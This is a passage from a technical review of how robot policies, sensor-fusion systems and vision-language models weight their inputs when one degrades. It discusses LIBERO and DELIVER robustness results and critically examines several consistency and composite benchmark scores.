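LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on, with only slightly different starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects farther and tested policies that had scored above 90% on the standard version. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely soon after the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. In LIBERO-PRO's tests with changed positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, while the other two policies' success rates fell to zero.

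The policies often reached for the place where the object had been during training, even when the researchers had removed the object. This looks like too strong a prior about the object's position, although a policy might also reach there because it can't locate the object in the new image.

Zhou and colleagues also found that nonsense instructions barely changed the movements, and concluded that the policies are largely insensitive to language. In their example, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. As Xie and Alanwar point out, such examples come from LIBERO-Object, where the layout already identifies the task, so the conclusion doesn't extend to LIBERO-Goal.

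Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested a wider range of changes. They moved the external camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They also changed the arm's starting joint positions, rewrote the instructions, and added or moved objects. Newer policies have since taken the same tests, including one evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026) and another introduced in *ΔWAM* (2026). The table gives success rates:

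| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Robot start changed | Instruction rewritten | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 10.4% | 38.7% | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 68.9% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 31.9% |
| Policy in *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% | Not given |
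| *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 58.4% |

The newest policies cope much better with a changed starting position, but their success rate still falls by a third or more when the camera moves. A policy that handles one kind of change well may also handle another badly. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, scored 88.6% with rewritten instructions but 9.8% with a moved camera.

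In the first two rows, the wrist camera appears to add less than two points on the standard test, but the version with a wrist camera leads by 46 points when the external camera moves. In another test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, and three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded on 43 to 67% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. These policies can therefore rely at least partly on the wrist camera when the external camera fails.

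The wrist camera can also hide how badly a policy handles the external camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes tests that therefore mask the wrist camera throughout training and evaluation.

A moved camera usually still captures the information a robot needs. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes and viewpoints, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so missing information can't explain most of the original failures. Those failures may have come from misinterpreting an unfamiliar view, which can make a policy fail even if it gives that view a sensible weight relative to its other inputs.

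*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), the newest of these studies, tested seven policies with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Average success ranged from 79 to 97% without disturbances and from 40 to 63% with them. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% on the undisturbed tasks but averaged 57.4% and 49.7%, respectively, under disturbance.

One of the disturbances removed the robot's readings of its own position. At the strongest setting, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA kept at most 7% of their normal success rate. The other four policies did about as well as they had at the mildest setting. The tasks must therefore be possible without those readings, and the first three policies failed to use their cameras to make up for the loss. The results don't show whether the four stable policies adapted to the loss or had never made much use of the readings.

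Chen and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with Xie and Alanwar's. When they added competing content to the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT kept less than 1% of its normal success rate, even at the mildest setting. If the policy ignored instructions on LIBERO-Object, which makes up a quarter of the tasks, it should have kept about a quarter of its success rate. The length or format of the extra text may have disrupted the policy without directing it to another task.

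### Separating lost information from a failure to fall back

A system that loses an input may do worse for two reasons. The input may have contained information that no other input provides, which reweighting the others cannot recover. Or the remaining inputs may contain enough information for a better result than the system gets from them.

Three scores can separate these causes:

1. the full system's score with every input;
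2. the score of a system trained only on the inputs that remain;
3. the full system's score after it loses the other inputs.

When a system loses an input, its score can drop both because information is missing and because the system fails to fall back on the inputs that remain. Suppose a system scores 90 with sound and video and 70 with sound alone, while one trained only on sound scores 85. The 5-point drop from 90 to 85 estimates the effect of losing the video's information, and the 15-point drop from 85 to 70 is the failure to fall back on sound.

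Published results allow this calculation for DELIVER, a set of simulated driving scenes introduced in *Delivering Arbitrary-Modal Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A system must assign each pixel to one of 25 classes, such as road, pedestrian or traffic sign. Its inputs are colour camera images, a depth map, LiDAR data (distances measured with laser pulses) and data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The system's score is the average over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

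Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, tested five systems trained with all four sensors by replacing the data from some of the sensors with zeros. *Learning Modality-agnostic Representation for Semantic Segmentation from Any Modalities* (2024) reports a score of 57.2 for a system with the same type of image encoder trained on the colour camera alone. The last two columns use that score to split the loss from keeping only the colour camera into two parts.

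| System | All sensors | No colour camera | No depth | Colour camera only | Lost information | Failure to fall back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 51.0 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 34.7 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 54.9 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 41.3 |
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 58.4 | 42.8 | 42.7 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 58.3 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 55.7 | 33.7 | 30.9 | 11.0 | 26.3 |

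With all sensors working, the five systems score within about two points of one another. With only the colour camera, their scores range from 15.9 to 42.7. In every case, the system's failure to fall back on the camera lowers its score more than the lost information does, and for CMNeXt this failure accounts for about four fifths of the drop. MAGIC and MAGIC++, which choose their main sensor according to the data, fall back best but still score about 15 points below the camera-only system.

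CMNeXt's dependence on depth is a bigger weakness than its dependence on the colour camera, because it lost 43 points without depth and about 15 without the camera. Liao and colleagues instead stress that it depends too much on the camera, citing the 15-point drop.

Liao and colleagues also tested a milder failure, which gives even clearer evidence. They left the colour camera intact and zeroed only a quarter of the data from each of the other sensors. The five systems scored between 44.0 and 47.7, about 10 to 13 points below the camera-only system. Lost information can't explain that gap, because the five systems still had everything the camera-only system has, plus three quarters of the data from the other sensors.

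Bad weighting may be only part of the explanation. A system may also read a zero in a depth map as a real measurement and mistake missing data for a surface. Joint training may also have left the system's colour encoder weaker than one trained alone. The comparison shows that the systems fail to use the inputs they have, but not which of these faults is responsible.

The choice of reference also matters, because a better camera-only system would reduce the estimated loss of information and increase the estimated failure to fall back. This could be important for sensors that seem useless alone. The five systems scored at most 3.2 with only the event camera or only LiDAR, but these low scores don't prove that the sensors contain almost no useful information. *CHARM* (2025) shows example scenes in which a system trained to handle any combination of sensors produced good results from either sensor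 alone, while two of the five, CMNeXt and MAGIC, failed.

Liao and colleagues also added noise to the sensors. At the lowest noise level, CMNeXt's score fell from 66.3 to 35.2, which was still the best of the five systems, while GeminiFusion's fell to 5.5. At the highest level, CMNeXt scored 2.3, the worst of the five. But the noise affected all four sensors at once, so no system had a clean input to rely on. These scores measure tolerance of noise and provide little evidence of whether a system would rely less on a bad sensor and more on a good one.

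### Models trained with images and tested without them

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same three-way comparison to models that classify text and images. It tests nine designs on three datasets, giving 27 comparisons. Some designs joined a text encoder to an image encoder, and one used BLIP-2, an older vision-language model.

In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the model trained and tested with both text and images did best, the model trained and tested on text alone came second, and the model trained with both but tested without images came last. The multimodal model had seen all the text that the text-only model had, so in those 26 comparisons at least part of its drop in performance came from failing to use the text as well as the text-only model did.

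Removing the images lowered the F1 score by an average of 4.74 points, with losses ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100. The losses reflect both the missing information and the models' failure to fall back on the text, so the average doesn't measure how badly the models weight their inputs. Losses tended to be larger in designs where text and image features interact more closely, and the largest loss was in one of these.

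Sui and colleagues then changed a single layer in each multimodal model to make it more like the corresponding layer in a text-only model. This improved results without images and largely preserved results with them. The models had probably kept much of their ability to use text, and part of the problem was how they combined text with the missing image.

These models are classifiers trained for specific tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants, which handle many text-only requests. A system could in principle switch to a text-only model when an image is missing, but when the image is blurred, it first has to judge how much to rely on it.

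### Physical sensors and robots

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, including Xie and Alanwar's robot trials, the three LIBERO robustness benchmarks and the DELIVER scores. The physical evidence comes from laboratory trials and recorded driving data, which don't show how often robots or vehicles fail this way in everyday use.

The driving studies had mixed results. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a substantial loss of accuracy in systems that combine cameras and LiDAR when one sensor is missing or corrupted, and reports that an added component reduces the loss. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), clean LiDAR compensated for a partly covered camera. With 90% of the LiDAR covered, adding a clean camera gave better results than the covered LiDAR alone. The camera therefore helped, but a stricter test would compare the combination with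 the clean camera alone, because adding nearly useless LiDAR could give worse results than using only the camera.

Misaligned sensors can cause the same kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a loose LiDAR mounting, with random shifts of up to one degree and one centimetre, and found that combining the misaligned data could make some systems less accurate. *RAF* (2026) addresses both misalignment and bad weather in a system with a camera, LiDAR and radar. It estimates how reliable the camera is at each pixel and reduces its influence where rain, snow or fog has spoiled the image. On K-Radar, a set of real drives that includes bad weather, RAF did better overall than systems with only LiDAR and radar, though the camera could still have reduced accuracy in some cases.

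For robots, the most direct physical evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who tested π0.5 on a real arm with ten trials per instruction. In one scene, they placed three identical cups in a row and trained the policy with 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one for each of the others. The arm touched the left cup on 20% of trials when asked for it, and the right cup on 30%. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations imbalanced, and ten trials give only a rough estimate. Still, each task required almost the same movement, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why the arm so often failed to reach the requested cup.

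## Consistency scores and composite scores

Estimation and conflict experiments produce separate errors and weights for every model, task and level of noise. These results are hard to compare, so several research groups have proposed condensing them into one or two scores that developers could report beside accuracy.

Like any test of how a model combines its inputs, such a score has to get worse as the weights get worse, and a useless model shouldn't be able to score well. Two imaginary models make good checks, one that gives the same answer to every question and one that reads its inputs but never adjusts its weights.

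### The Bayesian Consistency Score

Ma and colleagues created the Bayesian Consistency Score to detect sensible changes in a model's behaviour even when its accuracy has little room to improve. They calculate it for each of the three BayesBench tasks that have images:

1. They describe the model's answers as a mixture: answer = (1 − w) × true value + w × prior value. They then find the weight on the prior, w, that best fits the answers. If the true ratio of two lines is 0.30, the prior value is 0.50 and the model answers 0.34, w is 0.2.
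2. They change the conditions in five ways, one at a time, and fit w again. They tell the model that the data are noisy and that it should "behave like a Bayesian observer", give it the range of recent values, blur the images by a constant amount, blur them more and more, or show it a longer history of 20 trials. Each change should make an ideal observer rely more on its prior.
3. They score a change as +1 if w rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. If the new w is above 0.9, the score is 0, because the model is then almost ignoring what it sees.
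4. They add up the five results, which gives a score from −5 to 5 for each task and from −15 to 15 for all three.

In the line example, if blur moves the answer from 0.34 to 0.38, w rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the model gets +1.

The table shows the published scores for each task, with their sum and the sum rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Line ratio | Marker | Maze | Sum | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
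| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

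The scores include fractions, probably because they are averages over resampled data. If every change in w were due to chance, the sum would average zero but typically land three to five points above or below it. The four lowest sums could therefore easily be due to chance, and a rescaled score of 0.5 means no consistency.

### Why GPT-5 Mini came first

GPT-5 Mini has the highest sum of the nine models, although its efficiency was poor because it gave too much weight to a weak maze image. Its consistency score on the maze alone is the second highest.

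The two results don't contradict each other, because the consistency score measures the balance between the prior and the stimulus, not between text and image. In both blur tests, Ma and colleagues used answers from images alone, because a shift towards the text would have confounded the measurement. These tests therefore can't show whether a model relies more on the text when the image gets worse. The other three tests use answers from both inputs, but measure only how far the answers move towards the prior.

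Relying too much on a poor image could raise the score. Suppose a model reads the text exactly, but its estimates from the image are shifted halfway to the prior value. If it gives the image a weight of 0.1, its combined answers have a fitted w of 0.05. If a new instruction makes it double the image weight, w rises to 0.10 and the model gets +1, although its answers are worse.

Counting no change as +1 also means that the imaginary model that never adjusts its weights would get the maximum of 15 if its fitted weights came out exactly equal each time. Noise in real measurements should make such ties rare, except when the weight on the prior, w, is near zero. This weight can't be negative, so if a model's answers are almost exact, w starts near zero and can stay the same or rise but hardly fall. GPT-5 Mini's text answers on the maze were nearly exact, and its combined answers were also close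 to the truth. The floor at zero may explain part of its high score and part of the general tendency for accurate models to score well.

### The direction of a change and its size

Ma and colleagues score only the direction of a change because its correct size depends on the model. A model that still reads a blurred image well should rely on its prior only slightly more than it would on a clear image.

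That is a fair reason to score only direction, but doing so discards important information. A score based on direction would have rated all six models in Xie and Alanwar's marker experiment equally, although the models' slopes differed widely. Size is also hard to measure. Those slopes changed by a factor of about 1.4 depending on which kind of error the researchers assumed for the text, and the weights shifted with the wording of the prompt.

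Researchers who study how language models update their beliefs from text have also measured how large the updates are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares a model's probabilities with those calculated for a Bayesian observer, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. A model that raises a probability from 50% to 51% when it should raise it to 80% moves in the right direction but still scores poorly.

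Even an exact match with Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee good answers. Chen, Jörke and colleagues found in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* that models often performed better when their updates broke the rule than when they followed it exactly. They conclude that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. A model can combine its evidence perfectly and still be misled if it misjudges how reliable that evidence is, so a consistency score has to supplement accuracy rather than replace it.

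### The BayesBench composite

Ma and colleagues also combine consistency with accuracy and efficiency. Their overall BayesBench score is the mean of three factors:

- **Accuracy:** 1 − (normalised error ÷ 2), averaged over all four tasks. A normalised error of 2 or more earns nothing.
- **Efficiency:** the average of the model's efficiencies against the two reference combiners, over the three tasks with images.
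- **Consistency:** (consistency score + 15) ÷ 30. The paper describes this factor as an average over tasks, but a range of −15 to 15 fits only the sum.

If the imaginary model always answers the middle of the range, its overall score is 0.67, despite ignoring all its inputs. Its normalised error is 1 and its accuracy factor is 0.5. Its efficiency is 1, because merging two identical answers gives the same answer again. Its prior weight is above 0.9 in every test, so its consistency score is 0 and its consistency factor is 0.5.

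The ranking of real models depends heavily on how the factors are scaled. Accuracy and consistency can't exceed 1, whereas efficiency has no upper limit. The table compares two invented sets of factors, with consistency values that match those of GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick:

| Model | Accuracy | Efficiency | Consistency | Mean of all three | Mean without efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
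| First | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The second model scores clearly higher overall, but would score lower than the first if efficiency were left out. Its normalised error is 0.20, ten times the first model's 0.02, yet this lowers its overall score by only 0.03. The difference in efficiency raises it by 0.23. Equal weights in the formula therefore don't give the three factors equal influence on the ranking.

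Ma and colleagues defend their composite as a "holistic summary" of capability and behaviour, and argue that the other two factors still separate models when accuracy no longer does. They also publish the three factors beside the total, which partly answers the objection. Llama-4 Maverick, for example, came first overall because of its efficiency and consistency. Without the breakdown, readers would have no reason to ask whether its efficiency came from good weighting or from a reference that was easy to beat.

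### A composite for misleading documents

Basavaraj and Chandel multiply their factors instead of averaging them, so a model can't fully make up for one very bad result with a good one. Their robustness score is

(accuracy under stress ÷ accuracy on clean inputs) × (1 − calibration error).

The stress tests use blurred or cropped images, extra false documents, or a single document that contradicts the image. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

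Multiplication can also hide differences between models. LLaVA-1.6 and a much smaller LLaVA model have almost identical robustness scores, 0.361 and 0.357. LLaVA-1.6 keeps about 52% of its clean accuracy under stress and has a calibration error of 0.30, while the smaller model keeps 45% and has a calibration error of 0.20. A user who never sees the models' confidence would probably prefer LLaVA-1.6, but a system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a person for help might do better with the smaller model.

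The researchers also propose a Grounding Illusion Score. Among the questions that a model answers correctly with a true document, it is the share on which the model switches to the document's answer when the document is false. The table compares this score with the weights that they measured separately:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Grounding Illusion Score | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
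| InternVL3-8B | 92.7% | 34.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2% | 47.9% | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9% | 62.3% | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 92.5% | 71.4% | 1.32 |

This score measures something that accuracy does not. The four models' accuracies on clean inputs are within two points of one another, but the models differ by a factor of two in how often a false document changes their answer. In a smaller run of 500 questions, a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 96.8% on clean inputs and 34.1% on the Grounding Illusion Score.

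But the score doesn't isolate how much weight a model gives to text. InternVL3 gives text too little weight relative to images, yet it still switches to the false answer on about a third of the questions it had answered correctly. Strong evidence from the text may explain some of these switches, as it may for the earlier reports of "blind faith in text".

Some of those switches may have little to do with the document. Basavaraj and Chandel paired questions so that the image supported one answer and the document another, then swapped the two. Depending on the model, 28 to 41% of pairs got the same answer both times, whichever source supported it. A test in one direction would count about half of these cases as following the text, not all of them as Basavaraj and Chandel write, because in the other half the preferred answer comes from the image. Testing both directions is still an easy way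 to separate a preference for text from a preference for a particular answer.

### Consistency across formats

Other scores compare a model's results on the same content in different modalities. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each in six versions. In every version, the context is in one modality (text, sound or vision) and the four options are in another. For example, one version might give the model a recording of a bark and four pictures to choose from, and another might give it a picture of a dog and four recordings.

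The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the six versions measures its consistency. Among the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. People averaged 91.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

A model with a low standard deviation can still be inaccurate. PandaGPT had the lowest of all the models tested, 0.5 points, because it scored about 25% on every version, which is what random guessing would achieve. Equal accuracy on two versions also doesn't mean that a model got the same questions right. If it scores 70% on both, the share of questions it got right both times could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

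Two further measures show where the differences arise. The modality gap compares versions in which only one modality changes. For text and sound it is

(vision to sound − vision to text) + (sound to vision − text to vision),

where each term is the accuracy with the context in the first modality and the options in the second. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8), or about −49. The figure adds two differences, so replacing text with sound cost the model about 24 points on average. The gaps were −33 between vision and sound and about −15 between text and vision.

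The directional gap is the difference in accuracy between a version and its reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6% when it saw a picture and chose a text, but 79.8% when it read a text and chose a picture, a gap of 8.8 points. Choosing among four pictures may be harder than choosing among four short texts. People also did better with text options, by 3.8 points, so perhaps only the remaining 5 points reflect a weakness of the model.

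None of these measures shows how a model weights two sources for the same answer, because the context comes in only one modality. In a small additional test, Wang and colleagues gave three Gemini models both sound and vision as context:

| Model | Standard deviation across versions | Sound only | Vision only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.7 | 52.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | 63.7% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
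| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.7 | 71.0% | 88.6% | 89.8% |

The paper describes the gains as consistent, but adding sound lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by more than five points. That model may have relied too much on sound, the weaker input. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results varied the most across the six versions, yet it gained the most from having both inputs, so consistency didn't predict how well a model combined its inputs, at least among these three.

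van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, compare individual answers instead of averages. They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. Their three measures are:

- **Render-equivalence rate:** questions with the same answer in all three formats ÷ all questions.
- **Cross-modality failure rate:** questions answered correctly in some formats but not all ÷ questions answered correctly in at least one.
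- **Coverage:** questions answered correctly in at least one format ÷ all questions.

The third measure, coverage, is necessary because a model can score perfectly on the other two by always giving the same answer. If it always chooses option A out of four, its render-equivalence rate is 100% and its failure rate is 0%, but its coverage is only about 25%.

For real models, the comparison can reveal ability that is lost when the format changes. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of one set of mathematics problems in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three. The researchers included only questions whose text the model had transcribed correctly from the picture, so misreading the text doesn't explain the difference.

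GPT-5 Mini ranked first of the 15 models, giving the same answer in all three formats on 90.7% of questions. When the researchers varied the font, resolution and colour of the pictures, it fell to 67.6% and third place. It can rank first here and still have poor efficiency on the maze, because a model can read two formats equally well but weight them badly when one is much less reliable. The instructions also differed, since van Sprang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and Ma and colleagues asked for only a number.

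### Equal use of modalities

A third approach measures whether a model uses its modalities equally. In *MissBench*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) study systems that recognise emotions and opinions from language, sound and video. They remove some of the inputs during training, either at the same rate for every modality or at different rates, and propose two indices.

For the Modality Equity Index, they remove each modality from the finished system, both alone and together with others, and record how much performance drops each time. They divide a modality's average drop by the standard deviation of its drops, then convert the results for all modalities into shares that add up to 1. The index is

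(log M − H) ÷ log M, with H = −log(sum of the squared shares),

where M is the number of modalities.

The paper's explanation of the index contradicts the formula. The formula gives 0 when the three modalities have equal shares (H = log 3) and 1 when one modality has the entire share (H = 0), but the paper states that 1 means perfect balance and 0 means that one modality dominates. The paper also treats low values as a sign of imbalance in one experiment and a rise as a sign of imbalance in another.

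Pham and colleagues trained one system, GCNet, on sound and video with half of the data missing on average. When they changed the missing rates from 50% each to 60% for sound and 40% for video, accuracy rose only from 64.6 to 65.0%, while the index rose from 41 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. The index was therefore sensitive to something that accuracy was not, but it is unclear from the paper whether the system became more or less balanced. The index value of 41 also had a standard deviation of 32 points across runs, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

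Dividing by the standard deviation can also overstate a modality's contribution. Suppose a system scores 80 with all three modalities, 79 with any two, 78 with only language or only video, and 50 with only sound. Sound is nearly useless here. But every combination without sound loses 1 or 2 points, and because these drops are so similar, dividing their average by their small standard deviation gives a large number. Sound gets a share of 68%, and language and video get 16% each.

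The second index, the Modality Learning Index, concerns training. At each step, the researchers measure how strongly the examples that contain a given modality push the system's parameters, and how much the size of that push has changed since the previous step. The index is

[average difference between one modality's change and the mean change ÷ largest mean change]^(1/M).

An index of zero means that the pushes always change by the same amount, even if they aren't equal. If the push from language grows from 10 to 11 while the push from sound grows from 1 to 2, both change by 1 and the step adds nothing to the index, although language still has far more influence. For GCNet with sound and video, the index fell slightly, from 18.2 to 17.0, when the missing rates became unequal. Outsiders can't calculate the index for a commercial model because it requires access to the training process.

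### Same answers, equal use and correct weights

These scores measure different properties, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on another. In the clock example, the caption has an error of 5 minutes and the photograph an error of 10, so the best weights are 0.8 for the caption and 0.2 for the photograph.

| Model | Same answer from either input alone | Equal use of both inputs | Correct weights |
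|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers ten past ten | Yes | Yes, it uses neither | No |
| Gives each input a weight of 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Gives the caption 0.8 and the photograph 0.2 | No | No | Yes |

Only the last model makes the best use of its inputs, and it would fail a test of either of the other properties. When one input is worse than the other, a model should answer differently depending on which input it is given alone, and it shouldn't use the two equally.

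Basavaraj and Chandel tested a rule that replaced a model's answer with its image-only answer whenever the two disagreed. The rule raised accuracy by 19 to 48 points when the document was misleading. But it lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points when the document was correct and the image was heavily blurred, so disagreement was a useful warning only when the image was good.

Balanced weights can also be wrong. Qwen2-VL's ratio of text weight to image weight is 0.94, close to perfect balance, but the individual weights are 0.70 and 0.75, and an ideal observer that relied on the model's own evidence would set both to 1. The model therefore gives both inputs too little weight, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

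### What behaviour can establish about strategy

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies psychologists' criteria for construct validity to language-model benchmarks. A valid score should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not just follow scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

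The consistency scores do poorly on the first criterion if they are all supposed to measure one ability. Phi-4 gave the same answer in every format on only 14.9% of questions, compared with 84.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But Phi-4 has the higher Bayesian Consistency Score, 5.5 compared with 3.5, even though it adjusted its weights the least of the six models in the marker experiment. The Bayesian score also does poorly on the second criterion, because it tends to rise with accuracy. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that a related measure for text-only models also rises with general capability. These correlations may reflect a real connection, but they make it harder to show that either score measures a separate ability.

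*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that scores that meet both criteria can help predict whether a model will succeed at new, related tasks. For cue combination, a good test would be whether a score from estimation tasks predicts how the same models respond to misleading captions. A composite that averages unrelated properties is unlikely to predict this well.

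Philosophers disagree about what such a score would show. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defines an ability by its relations to other abilities, partly to avoid assuming that the ability exists as a distinct thing inside the model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds it more promising to lay out the argument from a score to its interpretation and check each assumption. By that standard, anyone who publishes a composite score should justify how they scaled and weighted its parts.

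Readers can read more into a score's name than the evidence supports. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticises studies that infer a human ability from answers that merely look like its product. Similarly, a model with a high Bayesian Consistency Score doesn't necessarily use Bayes' rule. Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as behavioural and say that explaining how a model produces the behaviour would take further work.

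Behavioural evidence is better at ruling out strategies than at confirming one. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes this point about comparing models with people: different behaviour implies different mechanisms, but similar behaviour doesn't imply shared ones. For example, if a model's image weight stays the same under heavy blur, the model isn't weighting the image by its reliability. If the weight falls, the model might be blending its inputs by reliability, or it might be switching to the text more often.

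Careful experiments can still narrow the choice. Besides comparing blending with switching, Barua and colleagues tested how much weight the models gave their prior preferences. In three of the four models, the weight was close to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. In Qwen3.5-4B it was between 0.53 and 0.66, so that model underweighted its prior relative to Bayes' rule, which a single consistency score would not show.

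*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a 2026 conference talk, argues that behaviour reveals less about strategy in language models than in people. Psychologists know a good deal about which strategies are plausible for a person and how factors such as attention affect results. Researchers know much less about the strategies that language models learn, or how details such as prompt formatting influence them. The talk concludes that examining a model's internal workings can distinguish between explanations when behaviour alone cannot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that the strongest evidence comes from changing those workings and observing the effect, but describes such evidence as scarce.

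This limitation matters less for weights than for strategies. Researchers can measure a weight from behaviour alone. They need to know the strategy only if they want to predict what a model will do under conditions they haven't tested.

### What to report beside accuracy

A few direct measurements reveal more than the composites do. Suppose that blur raises the photograph's error in the clock example from 10 minutes to 30. The ideal weight on the photograph then falls from 0.20 to 0.03. The table shows how five models that read both inputs equally well would differ:

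| Model | Photograph's weight, sharp | Photograph's weight, blurred | Error with both, sharp | Error with both, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.20 | 0.03 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Ignores the photograph | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gives the photograph twice the ideal weight | 0.40 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Keeps its weights fixed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Switches between the inputs | 0.20 | 0.03 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

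The model that ignores the photograph and the one that overuses it have the same errors at both levels of blur, so only their weights distinguish them. The fault in the model that switches shows only in its error, because its average weights are ideal.

Six measurements are enough to detect all of these failures: the error from the caption alone, the error from the photograph alone at two levels of blur, the photograph's weight at the same two levels, and the error with both inputs at one of them. The first three show how well the model reads each input and determine the ideal weights. Comparing the measured weights with the ideal ones shows whether the model ignores an input, overuses it or fails to adapt when the blur changes. The last measurement shows whether the model gains as much accuracy from combining the inputs as its weights should allow.

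Researchers could measure the weights by introducing small conflicts between the caption and the photograph. When the answers are words, they can use the strength of the evidence from each input instead of the errors. If a developer trained the system on several modalities together, researchers can also measure the error of a comparable system trained only on the weaker modality, to find what joint training left unlearned.
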